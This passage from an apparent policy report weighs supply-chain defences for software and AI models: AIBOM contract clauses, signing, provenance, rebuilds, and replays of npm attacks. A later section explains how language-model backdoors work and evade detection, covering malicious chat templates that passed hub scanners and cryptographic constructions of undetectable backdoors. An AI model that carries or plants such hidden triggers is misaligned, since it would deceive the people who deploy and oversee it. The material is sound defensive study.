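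Their second concern is demand, which they think governments and companies can act on immediately. They have drafted a contract clause that requires a supplier to keep an inventory of the software, models, datasets, tools and services in its AI system, good enough for the supplier to assess a new threat quickly. The supplier can keep the inventory private but has to be able to answer questions about it. For example, if a government agency bought the insurer's software, it could ask whether any product used revision 7be2 of Heron-8B. The insurer would have to answer from its records and say so if it didn't know.

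Friedman and Leiserson acknowledge that their plan needs both demand from buyers and an agreed list. Talks on the list could drag on for years without demand, and if there were no agreed list, buyers would demand different bills of materials and suppliers would unite against the idea. Buyers would also have to trust the supplier's word that the private inventory exists. To deter lying, Friedman and Leiserson would rely on contract law and the laws against defrauding the government. They also want the timetable to end with suppliers giving AIBOMs directly to customers.

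The draft legislation gives officials 540 days to settle the list and another 180 days to change the rules for government contracts. If it had become law in June 2026, when the proposal was published, it would have brought AIBOMs into those contracts in about June 2028.

### The case against mandates

Opponents of mandates make several different arguments, and each has a different answer.

**Secrecy.** Many of the largest developers treat their training data and their models' lineage as trade secrets. Friedman and Leiserson would let suppliers leave such fields blank if they marked the information as unknown or undisclosed, and they hope visible gaps will gradually embarrass developers into being more open. But they admit that the gaps would be most common for the most widely used models, so a mandate with this exemption would produce the least information about the suppliers on which most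 companies depend. Removing the exemption would probably provoke much stronger opposition. The Cyber Resilience Act avoids the conflict by keeping bills of materials confidential between manufacturers and authorities, which makes them useless to customers.

**The burden on small publishers.** The EU accepted much of this argument when it exempted unpaid open-source work and protected stewards from fines. But rules for companies can still affect volunteers, because a manufacturer that has to vet a free component will ask its author for documents, and the author may have no time or reason to reply. The same would happen under Friedman and Leiserson's plan, since they think suppliers should be reluctant to use components without basic records of identity and origin. Government contractors might then abandon many community models on Hugging Face, where few owners accepted a bill of materials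 even when researchers had already written it for them. Opponents would call this a loss for open development, while supporters could reply that it would lead the market to start rewarding documentation.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a free component maintained by volunteers must report it to them and share any fix it writes. For a small project, this could outweigh the effort of answering the occasional request for paperwork.

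Larger companies also object to costs. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, raised concerns during the Commission's consultation on its guidance. The Coalition welcomed the final version partly because it made routine security fixes less likely to trigger disproportionate compliance work. The original concern was reasonable, since companies have a reason to delay fixes if a rule makes each one expensive.

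OMB argues that these requirements produce paperwork instead of security, and the evidence on AIBOMs gives this some support. A generator can produce a valid bill for a Hugging Face model whose owner documented almost nothing. Friedman and Leiserson consider it an advantage that a buyer can easily check whether a bill exists and is well formed, because this keeps compliance costs down. They add that if a product differs from its bill, the supplier may be in breach of contract. This deters suppliers only if someone compares the two, and the bills that most need checking, such as those for fine-tuned models, are also the hardest to check.

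The Cyber Resilience Act lets national authorities demand an SBOM from a manufacturer and fine the manufacturer up to €5 million, or 1 per cent of its turnover if that is higher, for supplying incorrect or misleading information. How often they will use these powers on AI products won't be clear until some time after December 2027.

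## How much risk do these practices remove?

The best evidence would show whether organisations that verify signatures, require provenance and keep bills of materials suffer fewer or shorter compromises than similar organisations that don't. No study published by late 2026 appears to make this comparison for models or datasets, and it would be hard to make because so few models are signed. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary software, where there are more packages, more recorded attacks and longer experience with these practices.

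### What would have stopped SolarWinds, Log4j and XZ Utils

Hamer, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Chain*, worked backwards from SolarWinds, Log4j and an attack on XZ Utils, a free compression tool that many Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing patches in October 2021, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a maintainer and released a version with a backdoor in February 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft developer, discovered it the following month because it affected performance.

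Hamer and colleagues collected the attackers' actions from 106 published reports and matched them to techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They then worked out which of 73 security tasks, drawn from ten frameworks including SLSA, would counter each technique. Because such judgements are subjective, they made the matches in four ways, one of which used a language model, and kept only those on which at least three agreed. Each task then received a score:

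*score = number of attacks it would help against × number of techniques it counters*

Role-based access control, which gives employees only the permissions their jobs need, had the highest score, 90 (3 attacks × 30 techniques). System monitoring scored 87, and boundary protection, such as firewalls, scored 75. Signing, provenance and SBOMs are not in the top ten. SLSA's requirements include only three of the 37 tasks (8 per cent) that would have helped against SolarWinds.

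This is a poor reason to give up signing, because the score favours controls that counter many techniques. The SolarWinds intruders used 94 techniques, many of them after they had reached customers' networks, and general defences counter a lot of those. A control that blocks only one step gets a low score even if the whole attack depends on that step. The ranking also doesn't account for what companies already do. *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025), which draws on 61 interviews at nine security-focused companies, reports an average adoption rate of 72 per cent for the group of tasks that includes access control and boundary protection. A company that already does these tasks well may gain more from one further down the list.

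Still, the result fits the TanStack attack, which began with a badly configured workflow rather than a missing signature. Hamer and colleagues also found that all 73 tasks together leave gaps, such as the lack of support for volunteers who maintain open-source software. They did not measure whether companies that had adopted a task suffered less.

### Do better practices go with fewer vulnerabilities?

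OpenSSF Scorecard is a free tool that scores a project's GitHub repository from 0 to 10 on practices such as code review and pinned dependencies. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2022) reported that packages with higher scores had more known vulnerabilities. Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, attributed that result to a small sample of 2,422 packages and incomplete vulnerability data. Well-run projects may also attract more people who look for and report flaws.

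Zahan and Williams repeated the analysis with 146,951 npm packages. They paired packages that scored above the median with packages below it of similar size, age, downloads, developer activity and number of dependencies. The higher scorers had an average of 1.9 fewer open vulnerabilities, compared with a mean of 16.4. But among the roughly 22,000 packages with data on repairs, the higher scorers took about 75 days longer to replace a vulnerable dependency after a fix came out, compared with an average delay of nearly three years. Higher scores tended to go with faster repairs in large, newer projects with many contributors, and with slower repairs in small, older ones.

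The study doesn't show whether signing reduces risk, because Zahan and Williams left out Scorecard's check for signed releases. Scorecard found no conclusive evidence on signing for 97.7 per cent of the packages. The link between scores and vulnerabilities may exist partly because Scorecard's overall score includes a check for unfixed vulnerabilities. Known vulnerabilities are also a different problem from malware that an attacker publishes with a stolen password.

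### Careful projects adopt provenance

Pairing similar packages helps control for confounding, where something else about the adopters, such as more careful staff, produces the result. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) show how large this effect can be in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*. They tried to rebuild the latest versions of 34,005 packages from npm, PyPI, crates.io (for Rust) and RubyGems (for Ruby), using only public information. They counted a rebuild as successful if it differed from the published package only in minor ways that don't affect the code.

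On PyPI, rebuilds succeeded about 43 percentage points more often for packages with provenance than for those without. Solarin and colleagues then rebuilt the same packages while ignoring their provenance, inferring the source version from other clues such as version labels. The success rate fell by only 3.6 points. The remaining 39.9 points reflected the kind of project that adopts provenance. On npm, provenance itself added 1.5 points and the type of project added 24.5. On RubyGems, provenance slightly lowered the success rate.

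A study that found fewer compromises among projects with provenance would have the same problem, since careful maintainers probably guard their passwords better too. Popularity distorts the comparison in the other direction, because attackers prefer popular packages, which are more likely to have provenance. Among npm packages that release regularly, *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found provenance on 51.4 per cent of popular packages and 25.9 per cent of randomly drawn ones.

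The same paper counts 1,654 hijacked npm packages, of which 17.5 per cent had provenance or a similar record before the attack. The hijacked packages seem less likely to have had provenance than packages that release regularly, which would suggest that it protects. But they seem more likely to have had it than packages in general, since Solarin and colleagues found it in only 2.0 to 6.6 per cent of all packages on the four registries. Whether provenance appears to protect packages therefore depends on the comparison group. The 17.5 per cent is also uncertain because a few worms each hit many packages, and Santos-Grueiro gives a range of 6.5 to 43.9 per cent.

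### Replaying real attacks

Santos-Grueiro comes closest to testing whether checking provenance stops attacks. Since November 2025, pnpm, a program for installing npm packages, has offered a setting that refuses any release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier release of the same package. Such a rule would have rejected the malicious axios releases. Santos-Grueiro replayed this rule, and separately a simple waiting period before new releases can be installed, on 41 malicious releases that attackers published with stolen passwords or tokens in 12 incidents between 2018 and 2026.

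| Rule | Malicious releases it would have kept out | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse weaker provenance | 17 of 41 | Blocks some genuine releases, including security fixes |
| Wait one day | 36 of 41 | Delays every update |
| Wait seven days | 40 of 41 | Delays every update for longer |
| Refuse weaker provenance and wait one day | 41 of 41 | Both |

The provenance rule worked in five of the 12 incidents, the only ones in which the package had already published provenance or a similar record. It would have flagged the two Ultralytics releases that attackers uploaded with an old token. It would have missed the LiteLLM releases because LiteLLM adopted attestations only after the attack.

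These results probably overstate how well the provenance rule works. Registries have deleted the malicious releases, so Santos-Grueiro had to reconstruct their records from incident reports. The rule also checks only that provenance exists, not which repository it names. Attackers could have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases past it, in most cases by attaching provenance from their own repository. Requiring provenance to name the expected repository would block provenance from an attacker's repository, but it would not protect a package that has never published provenance.

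Waiting did so well because the malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. However, the sample contains only attacks that people discovered, and most of those were easy to detect. The backdoored versions of XZ Utils were public for weeks, so a seven-day wait would not have kept them out. Some Linux distributions, including Debian, limited the damage by releasing new versions in stages.

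A waiting period is harder to apply to models. The attacker behind Mir2k added the malicious chat templates four days after uploading the models, so a one-day wait counted from the upload would not have blocked them. The wait would have to restart with every change.

### How many users check

The replay assumed that every user applies the rule, but few people seem to switch such checks on. Docker (2025) reported that fewer than 0.05 per cent of downloads from Docker Hub used Docker Content Trust, its system for verifying signatures on container images. Docker explains that an ordinary download never contacted that system. The figure leaves out checks by users who had moved to newer signing tools, but it shows that a feature achieves little if people have to find it and switch it on.

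*Nothing Breaks* (2026) looked for signature checks in code that AI agents had written. Of 9,659 changes to the files that control automated builds and releases, 23 mentioned a tool for verifying signatures. Seven changes added verification, and none removed it or made it optional. Projects whose changes mentioned no such tool may still verify signatures in files that the agents didn't touch.

Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had switched on pnpm's rule, and 37.1 per cent of them had made exceptions. Most of those exempted exact versions, which admits only the release the developers reviewed, but 290 exempted whole packages. A developer who exempts all of axios to install one genuine release would also let in the attacker's release.

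The overall benefit therefore depends on two numbers multiplied together:

*share of attacks removed ≈ share that the check stops × share of installations that perform it*

If a check stops 40 per cent of attacks and one installation in 100 performs it, it removes about 0.4 per cent of compromises. The real figure is slightly higher, because one user who notices a failed check can warn everybody else. Since the benefit depends on how many installations perform the check, GitHub's changes to its default settings after the TanStack attack may do more good than a better check that users must choose to use.

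### Which attacks each practice can reach

The practices also differ in which attacks they can address. In the table below, "prevents" means that a user who performs the check properly would reject the file before running it.

| Attack and example | Signing | Provenance | Bill of materials | Verifiable training | Independent rebuilding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alteration after release: the intruder at Hugging Face may have had the chance | Prevents: hashes no longer match the signed list | Prevents: hash no longer matches the record | Helps detect: a listed hash reveals the change if someone compares | Prevents: weights no longer match the signed record of training | Helps detect: a clean copy differs, for packages and some quantised models |
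| Impersonation: the fake Privacy Filter | Prevents, if the real developer signs and the user knows the account | Helps respond: may lead investigators to the source | Helps respond: finds products that contain the fake | Does nothing: an impostor can record his own training honestly | Does nothing: the copy matches the impostor's source |
| Malicious publisher: Mir2k | Helps respond: ties the files to an account | Helps detect, if the source is public and someone reads it | Helps respond: finds affected products | Does nothing: the harm was in the template and an added program | Does nothing if the harm is in the source |
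| Compromised build: TanStack | Does nothing: the genuine workflow signs the malware | Prevents at SLSA Level 3; below that, helps respond | Helps respond: finds the bad versions | Does nothing for packages; can reveal a changed training script | Helps detect: a clean rebuild differs |
| Poisoned data: expired web domains, so far only a demonstration | Does nothing: a signed list of addresses still verifies | Helps respond: shows which data came from the domain | Helps respond, if it identifies the exact copy | Helps respond: confirms which models used the data | Does nothing: repeated training learns the same backdoor |
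| Backdoored weights: the 2017 demonstration by Gu and others | Does nothing: the developer signs the backdoor | Helps respond: names who trained the model | Helps respond: finds models derived from it | Helps detect, if the developer departed from the declared training | Does nothing: ordinary training gives different weights each time |

These entries are based on how each practice works, since nobody has measured most of the effects. Some also depend on the details of the attack. Provenance works better against an impersonator who publishes a package on a public registry under the exact name of a company's internal package, hoping that the company's software will fetch the wrong one. A company that checks where its own packages were built will reject the copy. SLSA recommends this check, but it does not protect against an attacker who tricks a reviewer into approving harmful code, or against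 two trusted people who work together. The XZ Utils attack belongs with the malicious publishers because Jia Tan had the right to publish.

The attacks on model hubs in 2026 mostly involved impersonators and malicious publishers. Signing can prevent impersonation, but against malicious publishers, these practices only help people notice an attack or clean up after it.

### Behaviour that nobody can see in the file

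All five practices check files and records, whereas a backdoor is in how a model behaves. Model hubs also scan files, but they look for dangerous code. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) tested Hugging Face's scanning by uploading several GGUF models with malicious chat templates. The hub checked each upload for known malware and unsafe pickle contents, and ran scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. A poisoned copy of Microsoft's Phi-4 passed without a warning. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) also questions how well the hubs' scanners work and how their labels affect users' sense of security.

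A malicious template is readable text, and Malspark's later scan found some by searching for suspicious instructions. Weights are much harder to inspect, and testing a model's answers to random inputs is unlikely to reveal a backdoor. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 20,000, there are eight trillion possible sequences, and a million random tests would have a one in eight million chance of including the right one.

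Testers with access to a model's weights can examine its internal activity. Anthropic researchers reported in 2024 that a simple classifier applied to this activity could almost always detect when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, without knowledge of the trigger. But they had planted the backdoors themselves, and they cautioned that the method might not work on models trained in other ways. A company that downloads a stranger's model has no known backdoor on which to check the method.

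There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that any general detector can succeed, set out in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022). In one construction, the attacker adds to a classifier a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature made with a key only the attacker holds. If it does, the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it behaves as before. The attacker can turn an ordinary input into a trigger by making tiny changes that encode a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no feasible amount of testing by someone who can only send inputs will reveal the backdoor, because finding a trigger would require forging a signature.

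Someone with the weights might notice the extra component. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore gave another construction that hides the backdoor even from someone with both the weights and the training data. The attacker trains the model by the normal procedure on clean data, but secretly chooses the random numbers that the procedure starts from. Telling these numbers apart from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. A signed record of this training would truthfully list the right program and clean data. A verifier could block the attack by supplying the random numbers herself.

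The proof shows that a skilled attacker can build undetectable backdoors, but it doesn't show that the backdoors attackers actually use are undetectable. The construction that is undetectable even to people who have the weights also applies only to networks far simpler than a language model. Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to larger networks, but their method requires cryptographically scrambling the finished model, and a scrambled model would look odd to anyone who inspected it.

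Another reply is to remove the backdoor without detecting it, since detection may be impossible. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser and other colleagues showed how to do this for some simple kinds of function. The user sends the model several randomly disguised versions of her input instead of the real one, and calculates the answer from the results. None of the disguised versions carries the trigger. The method needs a precise mathematical relationship between the model's answers to different inputs, which language models don't have.

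A company therefore has to limit what a backdoored model could do. The insurer can give the assistant access only to the data it needs and check any commands before they run, as Hu and colleagues recommend for agents. Hamer and colleagues also ranked this kind of access control first for ordinary software.

### Faster responses

ENISA's *SBOM Analysis* (2025) says that companies that use SBOMs well can assess precisely how a vulnerability affects them. That is plausible, but no one seems to have published a measurement of how many hours SBOMs save. One US department spent 33,000 hours on Log4Shell, which gives an idea of how much time there was to save.

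The benefit of a bill of materials probably depends on how long a problem stays hidden. A malicious package that disappears within three hours has usually done its damage before anybody can search the bill. The bill then helps a company work out which machines installed the package and which passwords to replace. A poisoned dataset or backdoored base model might go unnoticed for years while other developers build on it, and finding the affected products would then be most of the work. Bills of materials should help most in these cases, but bills on Hugging Face most often lack the entries needed for them.

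### What the checks cost

Dealing with checks that fail for harmless reasons is a bigger burden than the computation needed for signing and hashing. Computation is a serious obstacle only for proofs of training.

Santos-Grueiro switched on pnpm's provenance rule and tried to install the latest versions of 1,000 popular npm packages and 997 recently updated ones. The rule blocked 1.6 per cent of the popular packages and 7.6 per cent of the others. One release of semver, a library that compares version numbers, caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. It was a security fix for an older version of the library, but a maintainer had published it by hand without provenance, so pnpm blocked it as a possible takeover. By September 2026, 994 of the repositories that used the rule had made an exception for that release.

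None of the rule variants that Santos-Grueiro tested could tell a recent fix published by hand from an attack. Comparing each release only with others in the same version series lets through the semver fix, but also one of the two malicious axios releases, the one the attacker published in an older series. A project can avoid the problem by publishing every fix through its normal workflow. The uuid library did this in May 2026, when it reissued a blocked security fix with the proper record.

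Rebuilding packages produces even more false alarms. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild packages that had no provenance but linked to a public repository. They could rebuild and match only about 27 per cent on npm, about 32 per cent on PyPI and about 65 per cent on crates.io, where every project uses the same packaging process. In the packages they examined closely, the most common cause of differences was a build tool or dependency that had changed version since the original build. A company that rejected every package it couldn't rebuild would be unable to use most of PyPI.

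Verifying every attestation for every dependency is also too much work for most organisations, according to SLSA. It suggests that a trusted organisation could do the checks once and publish a signed summary, which everyone else would verify instead. This would be less work overall, but a mistake by that organisation would affect everyone who relies on its summary.
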